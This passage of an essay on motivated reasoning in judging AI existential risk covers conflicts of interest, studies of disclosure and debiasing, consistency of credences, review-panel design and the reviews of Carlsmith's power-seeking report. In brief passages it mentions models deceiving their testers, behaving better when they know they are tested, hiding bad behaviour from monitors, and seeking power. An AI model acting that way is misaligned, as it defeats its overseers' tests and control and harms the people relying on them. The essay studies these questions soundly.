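Coxon, who left Anthropic before receiving any shares, told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If his warnings frighten investors, they could lower the value of those shares, but if Serazio is right about advertising, they could raise it. His suggestion that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable seems unlikely to raise OpenAI's share price.

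Even a sincere speaker can be mistaken. Suppose half of the researchers in Coxon's position would believe in the danger if it were real, and a quarter would believe in it if it were not. Suppose also that one speaker in five is a publicity seeker who would warn people in any case. The probability of a warning is then 60% if the danger is real and 40% if it isn't, a ratio of 1.5, which raises a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to 14%. If the speaker proves his sincerity by giving up a fortune, the ratio rises to 2 and the listener's estimate to 18%. Proof of sincerity helps, but the listener is still relying on researchers, a quarter of whom would believe in the danger even if it were not real.

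Giving up money also doesn't show that a person gained nothing. Someone who turns down $2 million wanted something else more, perhaps a clear conscience, the freedom to speak or other people's admiration. Kokotajlo later started a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his work and standing now depend on the danger being real. One admirer proposed raising money to replace part of what he had given up. Coxon's post made him famous within two days. The two men may not have been seeking these rewards, but the next person who considers resigning will know about them.

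A speaker can also earn trust by admitting something that weakens his case. Coxon told Mills that he was worried about what Anthropic would do under pressure later, but also that he had not seen it compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. Someone who only wanted to cause alarm would probably have left out the second point.

The public hears about these resignations because they are dramatic. Suppose the AI companies employ 4,000 researchers and engineers, and that one in a thousand would resign each year and warn the public even if the danger were small. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year would be 98%. A real danger could raise it only to 100%, so the fact that somebody resigned has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. The number of resignations would be more informative. Four would be expected in a year, so twenty would be strong evidence that something had alarmed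 the staff, unless they had mostly been persuading one another. Alexander says there are dozens of such people, but he is counting over several years and companies and doesn't say how many to expect.

Employees who leave because they think the danger is overblown seldom publish a letter about it, which makes leavers as a group look more worried than they are. Non-disparagement agreements like OpenAI's have the opposite effect, because worried employees who signed them had to keep quiet. Nobody knows which of these two groups is larger.

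### When disclosure makes advice worse

A listener can't discount an interest she doesn't know about, so journals and governments often require people to disclose theirs. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can backfire. Students at Carnegie Mellon University guessed the value of six jars of coins with advice from other students, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high.

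The table gives the averages, which Cain reports in his dissertation of the same title. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

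When the advisers had to disclose their interest, they raised their advice by another $4. Guessers who were told of the interest discounted the advice more than guessers who weren't, but the extra discount was less than $2.50, so their guesses were higher overall. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they feel less guilty once the other person "has been warned".

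The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only by luck, because the students generally underestimated the jars and the inflated advice pushed them towards the truth. Individual guesses varied more, and the typical error grew. To avoid this offsetting effect, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000.

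Other researchers have found that disclosure improves advice when listeners get feedback, when they can punish bad advisers, or when a profession has strong norms about putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In medicine, a doctor with a conflict usually believes her own advice, and nobody can prove she is wrong. Cain is defending his own earlier result, so his reply deserves some discount too. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran their own coin-jar experiment and also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse. They add that the requirement may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients.

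Advice about existential risk has the features that worry Cain and Banker. The adviser usually believes what she says, many different estimates are defensible, and nobody will learn the answer in time to hold her accountable for bad advice. If an engineer begins a talk by saying that she owns shares in an AI company, the audience learns something it needs to know, but she may then feel free to argue harder, and listeners may mistake her openness for reliability. They should use the disclosure to judge how likely she would be to reassure them if the danger were real, and should not trust her more because she made it.

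### Correcting for the same bias twice

Sources often repeat one another, so a single bias can reach a reader by several routes. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* describes a case from October 2026. Its writer distrusts the best-known people who worry about AI. A friend sent him a report by RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US government, and he thought its recommendations were sensible. But its footnotes led overwhelmingly to the people he distrusted: Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the institutes around them.

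He was right not to treat the report as independent confirmation. Suppose a charity's study deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5 after a reader allows for the charity's interest, and three later reports merely repeat it. Counting the study once raises her probability from 10% to 14%. Counting it again with each report raises it to 36%. RAND's analysts may have added something by checking the arguments they cited, and she can give them credit for that to the extent that they would have rejected bad ones.

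A reader who knows about the echo can make the opposite mistake and discount for the same interest more than once. Suppose the charity puts the risk at 20%, and a government office halves this to 10% because the charity has an interest in alarming people. A columnist notices that the office relied on the charity and halves the figure again, to 5%. A reader who distrusts the columnist's sources for the same reason halves it once more, to 2.5%. If halving was the right correction, the office had already made it, and the columnist and the reader should have left the figure at 10%.

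The same thing happens when a reader lists an author's motives and makes a deduction for each. Tobacco-linked authors may have been moved by money, loyalty to colleagues and pride in their earlier work, but the 94% already includes the effect of all three. A reader who starts from that record and then deducts more for the money counts the money twice.

Critics of the warnings repeat one another as well. Lennard, Seymour and Serazio published their essays within four weeks, and all three suggest that talk of extinction serves the companies. The argument deserves no more weight when a reader has seen it in three magazines than when they have seen it in one.

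## How reviewers can check their own reasoning

An evaluator who discounts other people's statements because of their interests should examine her own interests too. If she only thinks back over how she reached her estimate, she will probably conclude that no wish influenced it, even if one did.

### Why looking inward is not enough

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students about eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and the average American's at 6.8. Students in a later class thought they were less biased than their classmates, and travellers at San Francisco airport thought they were less biased than the other travellers.

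In another of their studies, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that 70–80% of people do this, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too highly. Some of the other 60 were surely right, but only about half of any group, here about 45 of the 91, can be better than its middle member. So roughly 34 of the 79 must have been wrong, many more than the 19 who admitted it.

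People were more candid about some faults. They didn't claim to procrastinate less than their peers, or to be better at judging how long a task would take. Pronin and colleagues suggest this is because such faults become obvious when the deadline passes and the work isn't finished. Someone who misjudges the risk of human extinction may never see her mistake exposed in this way, so we should expect her to be especially blind to her bias.

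Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, argues that people see less bias in themselves than in others partly because they look for it in their conscious thoughts, although it mostly works unconsciously. Intelligence doesn't seem to help. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that this blind spot was, if anything, larger in people with higher cognitive ability. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the same weak correlation (0.20) in two experiments with 1,057 people in total. People with higher ability showed less of some biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, but were just as prone to self-serving bias.

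Mandel and colleagues also doubt that the blind spot is entirely a mistake. Participants in these surveys have usually just read that people in general show a certain bias. If they then rate the average person as biased, they may only be believing what the researchers told them, and they haven't learned how biased they are themselves. This objection is weaker against the study of the 79 students, who had just shown the bias they denied.

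Admitting to bias doesn't prevent it either. West and colleagues found that people who recognized their own biases were no better at avoiding them.

Learning about bias can do harm. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that experts who say they are 99% sure are right only about 70% of the time. He added that she should apply this to herself too, but she was delighted and said she would use it all the time. An acquaintance used the same finding to dismiss experts, then trusted a long and shaky forecast of his own. Yudkowsky also told this man that clever people are good at arguing away evidence they dislike. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of doing this, without pointing to a flaw in his argument. An evaluator who has read about motivated reasoning could dismiss every opponent in the same way.

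### Exercises that researchers have tested

General advice to be fair doesn't work very well. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared it with a more specific instruction. Students with strong views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers told some to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more, and a similar one worked better in an experiment on judging people's personalities.

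Julia Galef recommends nearly the same question as one of several thought experiments in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). The question is easiest to apply to written objections. A reviewer who rejected an alarming study because it used an artificial scenario can check whether a reassuring study she accepted used a more natural one.

Listing the weaknesses in one's own case has also worked well in experiments. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of business students 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Each guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, while their legal fees mounted.

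The judge had awarded $30,560. On average, the motorcyclists' guesses were $21,783 higher than the drivers', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the average gap was $4,676 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. Paired students still often disagreed, but the driver was about as likely as the motorcyclist to expect the larger award. With only 49 pairs, the true reduction in the gap could plausibly be anything from about $3,000 to $31,000.

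In earlier research, members of the same group simply told students about the bias. This had no effect on the students' guesses or on how many pairs settled. The students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

In an experiment the group published in 1995, 28% of pairs failed to settle when the students knew their sides before reading the case, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that people become biased by evaluating information selectively. A reviewer of existential-risk arguments already knows who employs her, but she can write down what she thinks of a study's methods before she looks at its results.

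Later results are more mixed. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave the same lawsuit to 468 law students, who played the two sides' lawyers. Listing weaknesses made their predictions of the judge's award less biased, but not their opinions of what settlement would be fair. Only the predictions could be proved wrong, so the exercise may help a reviewer more when she estimates how often a model will deceive its testers than when she decides how much risk of extinction is acceptable.

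Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study in which a similar exercise did not reduce practising lawyers' overconfidence about their own cases. The researchers who ran that study suspected that the lawyers had more invested in the outcome. An engineer with shares in an AI company, or a researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI, is more like those lawyers than like students who played a part for an hour.

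Considering the opposite may change people's estimates without improving their reasoning. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* raises the possibility that people who have two opposing answers in mind simply settle on one in between. That works well in a lawsuit, where each side is biased in its own favor and the truth is probably in between. It could be a serious mistake for a reviewer who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, imagines the opposite and moves to 20%. She should raise her estimate only if she can name the argument or evidence she had underrated.

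She may also do better with a short list than a long one. In a 2002 experiment on hindsight bias, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to think of either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten became more biased, apparently because they struggled and took the difficulty as a sign that other outcomes had been unlikely.

### Training courses

Some longer training has done better than a simple warning. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a 30-minute video and a 60-minute computer game that taught people about several biases, including confirmation bias and the bias blind spot. SamiM, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the video reduced these biases by 19%. The game, which gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes, reduced them by about a third at first and about a quarter at least two months later.

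In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether the training also helped people who didn't know that anyone was studying their biases. As part of their courses, 290 graduate students worked through a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Their timetables determined whether they had the training before or after the case. Those trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which people tended to reach by looking only for evidence that confirmed their first idea.

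This is encouraging, but it is one study, and the students had nothing to lose by finding the better solution. In a 2021 review of research on such training, Hans Korteling and colleagues found only twelve adequate studies that had followed people for two weeks or more. Only one of these had tested whether the benefit carried over to a different kind of task. They concluded that there was too little evidence that the training substantially improves real-life decisions. Someone who takes a course also can't easily find out whether it worked, as SamiM looked for tests of these biases and found none.

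### Preparing for the unwelcome answer

People have proposed several other exercises, but nobody seems to have tested them on evaluators of existential risk. The arguments for them are reasonable, and most of the exercises take less than an hour.

One method, from an essay Yudkowsky published in 2008, is to leave yourself a line of retreat. Before asking whether a frightening conclusion is true, you assume that it is and plan how you would live with it. The dentist who read about the panel's 10% estimate could write down what she would do on the Monday after accepting it. She would probably go to work as usual, look for an organisation to support, write to a politician, and perhaps take her children on a holiday she had been putting off. She may find that her life would change less than she feared. Having a plan doesn't make the estimate more likely to be right, but it gives her less reason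 to resist it.

People who would be unhappy to conclude that the risk is low also need a plan. The charity researcher might work out what other jobs she could do, what she would tell her donors, and which of her friends would still want to see her.

Reviewers can take this exercise too far. Carlsmith has argued that people should try to bring their gut feelings about AI into line with what they believe on reflection. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student called Nathan writes that when his own gut feelings changed in this way, he examined his beliefs about AI more closely, but also became depressed, postponed his exams and found it harder to think clearly. He had a history of obsessive worrying and doesn't expect everyone to react as he did. For someone like him, a short written plan is probably safer than trying to feel the danger vividly.

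Before reading, a reviewer can also decide what would change her mind and when she will stop, so that she doesn't stop just when the evidence happens to suit her. She might allow two days for each chapter of a report and write down which findings would raise or lower her estimate, and by roughly how much.

The two lists have to be consistent with each other. If her estimate is 10% and she thinks a coming test has a 30% chance of an alarming result that would raise it to 20%, then a clean result must lower it to about 5.7%, so that the probability-weighted average of the two is still 10%. Carlsmith recalls hearing a worried person say in 2018 that he would accept evidence as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. That policy is incoherent, and so is a sceptic's policy of treating every clean test as proof of safety and every failed one as a flaw in the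 experiment.

### Arguing against a settled view

An evaluator who has defended the same view for years needs a stronger exercise, because she already has an answer to most objections. In 2009 Bostrom proposed that such people write a "hypothetical apostasy". She imagines that the world will end unless she writes one page persuading a jury that her view is wrong or seriously incomplete. The jurors are earlier versions of herself who believe that somebody has bribed her to write it. She therefore has to give them reasons they can check, because they won't take her word that she is older and wiser now.

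A reviewer who writes out the case against her own view shouldn't abandon that view just because the case is persuasive. Debaters come to believe in sides they were assigned at random, so a good writer might talk herself into almost anything. A more reliable sign of a problem in her reasoning is that the case includes an argument she finds strong and has never tried to answer.

Some of Galef's other thought experiments test for particular influences. If an evaluator suspects she agrees with her friends out of loyalty, she can imagine that they have all changed their minds and ask whether she would still hold the view. If she suspects she is defending past decisions, she can imagine that a stranger with no record to protect has just taken over her job, and ask what the stranger would conclude. People can give themselves comfortable answers to these questions, but sometimes their answers surprise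 them.

The reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord published in 2006, applies to judgements about what to do. They devised it for arguments about using medicine to raise people's intelligence. Someone who thinks that raising it would be bad has to consider whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she needs to explain why the present level happens to be best. An official who opposes slowing AI development by a year can ask herself whether she would like to speed it up by a year. If not, she has to explain why competition between companies has produced exactly the right pace.

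A reviewer may have a good reason to oppose a change in either direction, for instance because it could break contracts or upset a treaty. The test is meant to reveal an attachment to the way things are, so it won't help with a reviewer who consistently wants more speed or consistently wants less.

### Expecting to change your mind

Carlsmith noticed that many people who had not worried about AI became much more worried each time a better model came out. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But if they had expected it to be about that good, they could have worried earlier. He suggests that people imagine the AI systems they expect to see in a few years and ask how worried they will be then.

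If someone's credence in a catastrophe is now *p*, she can coherently assign a probability of at most *p*/*k* to that credence ever rising to some higher figure *k*.

If a person's credence in a catastrophe is 1%, she expects one to happen in 10 of 1,000 equally likely futures. In some of these futures, her credence will reach 10% at some point. If she trusts the judgement she will have then, she must expect a catastrophe in a tenth of those futures. Since she expects only 10 catastrophes in total, she can expect to reach 10% in at most 100 futures, a chance of 10%.

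If *q* is the chance of ever reaching *k*, just the futures where that happens contribute *qk* to the probability of a catastrophe. That can't be more than the total probability, *p*, so *qk* ≤ *p*, and *q* ≤ *p*/*k*.

| Credence now | Highest coherent chance of ever reaching 10% | Of ever reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% |

The rule also applies to pessimists, if we use the chance of survival. Someone who is 99% sure of doom gives survival a 1% chance, so she can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 10% or more.

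A sceptic can use the rule to check the conditions she sets for taking a danger seriously. Suppose she puts the risk below 0.1% but would raise her estimate to 5% if a leading scientific journal published the case for the risk. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of such an article, her estimate should already be at least 1%.

Carlsmith applied the same kind of reasoning to his own estimate. In 2021 he put the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. This implied that if such AI were built, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding a catastrophe. But when he imagined facing billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he decided that 5% had been too low.

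A reviewer can still coherently expect to grow more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, about someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, she will find a sign one mile ahead saying so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her current risk of death is 8%. She has an 80% chance of finding no sign, in which case the risk rises to 10%, and a 20% chance of learning that she is safe. She can therefore predict that she will probably become more worried, but only by two percentage points.

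Many people's estimates of the risk from AI depend on whether it becomes much more capable. Someone might think there is an even chance that AI will soon surpass people at nearly everything, a 4% chance of catastrophe if it does, and no danger if it doesn't. Her estimate of the risk should then be 2% now, with an even chance of rising to 4%. But if she suspects that she would put the risk at 40% once AI had surpassed people, one of her numbers is wrong.

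A reviewer who expects to become more worried later might be underestimating the danger now, or she might be predicting a panic that she would be wrong to trust, like a nervous flyer who knows that the plane will seem more dangerous once she is on board. She can't tell which from the rule that her current estimate should match the one she expects to hold later. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, who will have seen more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call.

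People also change their minds far more often than the rule allows. Someone whose estimate is 20% can give at most a two-thirds chance to reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-eighths chance to falling back to 20%. Ten such round trips should have a probability of no more than about 0.5%, yet Carlsmith reports that his level of worry varies from day to day. Grace's explanation is that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once. A reviewer whose estimate changes like this could write it down, with her reasons, on several days before settling on a figure.

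Nobody should keep an old estimate just to be consistent, since it may have been wrong. A person who said 0.1% last year and now finds good reasons for 10% should say 10%, even though her earlier self would have thought such a change very unlikely.

### Two reviewers of the same report

Two hypothetical reviewers with opposite interests, an engineer at an AI company and a researcher at a safety charity, could use these checks when reviewing the same report. Before reading it, the engineer puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and the researcher puts it at 20%. The engineer would find a high risk hard to accept, and the researcher a low one. Each writes a plan for living with the conclusion she wants to avoid, and both set aside the same amount of time for every chapter.

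The report rests on two experiments, one in which a model deceived its testers and another in which a monitoring system caught nearly all the bad behaviour staged to test it. The engineer multiplies her odds by 1.5 for the deception, because the scenario was artificial and only one laboratory ran it. She finds the monitoring result impressive and divides her odds by 4, so her estimate falls to 2%. The researcher multiplies her odds by 4 for the deception. She divides them by only 1.5 for the monitoring, since a model might behave better when it knows it is being tested, and her estimate rises to 40%.

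Both now ask how they would have treated each experiment if it had come out the other way. The engineer sees that the monitoring experiment also used an artificial scenario and came from a single laboratory. She settles on a factor of 2 for each experiment, which brings her back to 5%. The researcher realises that if the first model had been honest, she would have called the scenario too artificial to prove anything, so she lowers that experiment's ratio to 3. She keeps part of her objection to the monitoring result, because a model has more reason to hide bad behaviour from testers than to fake it. But she had used that point to dismiss almost the whole experiment, so she now divides her odds by 2. The two changes lower her estimate to 27%.

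They then imagine the news of the next three years. The engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that AI systems will be running month-long projects at her company without help, and that she would then put the risk at 12%. If the systems disappointed her, she thinks she would put it at 2%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 8%, which is higher than her current estimate of 5%. To be consistent with that 5%, she can give at most a 42% chance to her estimate ever reaching 12%.

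The researcher finds that she has been about 90% confident that her estimate will be 40% within three years. Her current estimate is 27%, so the most confidence she can coherently have in this is 68%. She had not imagined any good news. When she tries, she thinks of ways researchers might learn to detect a model's real aims, and decides that her estimate is equally likely to end up at 40% or at 14%. Those average 27%, so she doesn't change her estimate.

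| | Engineer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5% | 20% |
| First verdict | 2% | 40% |
| After imagining the opposite results | 5% | 27% |
| After imagining the next three years | 8% | 27% |

At first, the same report pushed the two women's figures in opposite directions, until one was twenty times the other. By the end, both figures were slightly higher than at the start, and the researcher's was about three times the engineer's. Most of the remaining gap was there at the start, and it could come from honest disagreement, older biases, or both.

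They could also easily have biased these checks without noticing. The engineer could have kept her 5% by deciding that month-long projects were unlikely after all, or that they wouldn't worry her much. The researcher could have made her figures consistent by raising one of them to 36%. They would need someone else to check whether they had favoured the comfortable choices.

### Overcorrection

A reviewer who knows she has a motive may lean the other way to be safe. Suppose the engineer's wish for a low figure has halved her odds, so that she says 5% when she would otherwise have said 9.5%. If she multiplies her odds by ten to make up for it, she gets 34%, which is more than three times too high and a larger error than the one she was trying to correct.

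A reviewer's distress at a high risk estimate is no evidence that the estimate is correct, because she would be just as upset if it were wrong. If she distrusts every argument that comforts her and accepts every argument that upsets her, she is still letting her feelings decide, but in the opposite direction. She may be tempted to do this because accepting a painful conclusion feels honest.

Changing one's mind can also bring rewards among people who pride themselves on facing facts. Herd writes in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that people who care about the truth sometimes enjoy changing their minds, which gives them some protection against bias. But that enjoyment could itself become a motive for changing them. An engineer who announces that she has come to fear her own work will probably impress more people than one who checked her estimate carefully and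 found it about right. A safety researcher who publicly decides that the danger was exaggerated may win similar admiration from sceptics.

An evaluator also needs to consider her motives together. The post *Comparative Bias* criticizes people for discussing biases one at a time, when a subject like existential risk attracts biases in both directions. It adds that people seem to assume most others are biased against their view, and seldom that others are biased towards it. The engineer's shares and her pride in her work may lower her estimate, while her worried colleagues and her wish to do something important may raise it. If she corrects only for the shares, she could end up further from the truth than if she had corrected for nothing.

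Correcting specific mistakes is therefore safer than adjusting the final figure by guesswork. When the engineer noticed that she had excused the monitoring experiment's artificial scenario, she knew what to change and had some idea of how much. If she then raised her estimate again because she owns shares, she might be correcting the same bias twice. She would have better grounds for an extra adjustment if she learned, for example, that reviewers who owned shares still gave lower figures after running the same checks than reviewers who owned none, when both groups had read the same evidence and started from the same estimates.

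## How to arrange a review so that others catch the bias

The engineer and the charity researcher needed somebody else to check whether they had favoured comfortable answers. Hiring an outside expert may not solve the problem, because an expert's judgement can shift towards whoever hired her.

### Who hires the expert

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the same offenders' files and score how dangerous each man was on two standard scales. Some believed they were working for the prosecution, others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation.

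Lawyers in real trials can pick experts whose views they already know, but nobody did that here, so the experts' apparent employer must have caused the difference. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the difference was much larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgement. Estimates of whether AI systems would permanently disempower humanity depend on judgement far more than either scale does.

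A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who earned a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that somebody might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment alone might have achieved less. Also, nobody can check a judgment about extinction risk by repeating a measurement, as they could with pollution.

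It seems unwise to let either an AI company or a campaign group pick the reviewers of a report on AI risk, or decide whether to hire them again. A body with no stake in the verdict could draw names from a list that both sides accept and pay the reviewers from a fund. The reviewers would still have their own friends and convictions, and somebody would have to decide who gets on the list.

### Arrangements for a panel

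If no disinterested reviewer exists, organisers can appoint people with opposed interests. The engineer looks hardest for flaws in the alarming chapter, and the charity researcher in the reassuring one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tested a similar arrangement on people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Some judged factual claims after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides, and others after hearing a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time. Hearing both sides led to more accurate judgements, though it helped the sceptics less.

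Reviewers on opposite sides can still share a bias. The engineer's company and the researcher's charity both look more important if AI is about to become extremely powerful, so neither reviewer has much reason to question that premise. The panel also needs someone who would be pleased to find that AI is an ordinary technology.

Reviewers should write down their estimates before they talk, because the first person to speak may pull the others towards her figure. This keeps them from copying one another, but it doesn't remove a bias they already share. Suppose nine reviewers make independent errors, each typically off from the true odds by a factor of 2.7. If the organisers average their log-odds, the typical error falls to a factor of about 1.4. But if half the variance in their errors is shared, because they have the same friends or the same hopes, the average is still typically off by a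 factor of about 2.1. Adding a thousand more reviewers of the same kind would only reduce that to about 2.0.

In *Nature* in 2015, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended a further precaution called blind analysis, which some particle physicists and cosmologists already used. A colleague or a computer program disguises the data, for instance by adding a secret number or swapping labels. The analysts decide which readings to discard and when to stop looking for mistakes, and only then see the real result. An AI company could do this when it tests whether a new model deceives people more often than the old one. Analysts who didn't know which model had produced a transcript couldn't apply a more lenient definition of deception to the new model. They could still have chosen a test that the new model was likely to pass. The method also can't help people estimate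 the chance that civilisation would recover from a disaster, because there are no data to disguise.

Making reviewers answer for their conclusions can help or harm. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of the research found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who care about accuracy and how they reached their answer. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to drift towards it, and if they have already committed themselves, they mostly defend what they said. An engineer who reports to her manager, or a researcher who reports to her donors, knows what the audience would like to hear. Organisers could tell each reviewer at the start that two people will question her for an hour, without naming them. However, accountable people sometimes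 give too much weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they are trying to use everything they read.

Recusal removes people with a stake, but the organisers have to decide which stakes count. Suppose three company employees put the risk at 2%, three academics at 5% and three charity researchers at 20%, so the panel's median is 5%. If the employees have to withdraw because they own AI shares, but the charity researchers may stay despite holding safety grants, the median rises to 12.5% though nobody has changed their estimate. If the charity researchers leave too, the panel loses two thirds of its members, including everyone who has seen a company's internal tests. It may be better to let people with a stake give evidence and answer questions, but not vote.

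Organisers can also pay for criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates about AI, but it collapsed along with the exchange that November. Such prizes could help correct the imbalance of effort that worries Sempere. However, the people being criticised often judge the entries, and they can find every one unconvincing. A referee could instead pay a fixed amount for each error that both sides recognise, whichever side the error favours. That would reward people for finding arithmetic mistakes and misquoted sources, but not for noticing that the whole report addresses the wrong question.

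### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked and a large funder of research on AI risk, asked a range of people to review his report on power-seeking AI. It published twelve of the reviews, two of them anonymous, with the reviewers' probabilities and some of Carlsmith's replies. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form.

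Judged by Murrie's experiment, this arrangement was risky because the author's employer chose the reviewers. Most of the reviewers it named also had ties to AI safety or effective altruism. They still disagreed enormously. The philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, and Soares put it above 77%, almost four million times higher. The median estimate was just under 3%, not far from Carlsmith's 5%.

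The foundation later paid a forecasting company, Good Judgment, to put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and could revise their answers until May 2023. The table compares their final medians with Carlsmith's figures and with the range among ten of the twelve reviewers. It omits Soares, who merged several premises, and an anonymous computer scientist who may have misread a premise.

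| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to use it | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| Humanity loses nearly all its power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
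| **Overall** | **5%** | **0.00002–65%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises and lower ones for the last three. A general wish for good news should have lowered all six, so this looks more like a specific disagreement about whether people would stop a failure before it became irreversible. Several reviewers disagreed about this too. One anonymous reviewer expected smaller accidents to warn people and prompt corrections, while Kokotajlo thought such warnings might never come and Soares doubted that people would respond to them adequately. Still, one very low figure makes the whole product small, so a person who wanted a low overall estimate could get one while giving high figures for the other premises.

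The reviews changed how the foundation asked its questions. Soares and another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, objected that listing the steps towards disaster pulls estimates down. When the foundation surveyed superforecasters, it therefore asked whether the product of their probabilities for the steps differed from the figure they would have given directly. The objection seems to hold for at least some people. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%.

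Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. He found their written arguments unpersuasive, he wasn't sure how much a good record on short-term questions should count for this one, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people giving lower figures. But he accepted that figures higher than his would have made him more confident, so their lower ones had to make him less confident, which is the same consistency he recommends to others. He still decided how far to move, and the main safeguard against his own bias was that anyone could read the reviews and disagree with him.

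### Eight weeks with the other side

AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for danger, and one participant recalled that his group had hardly argued. So in April and May 2023 the institute tried a more demanding arrangement, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on what evidence should change their minds.

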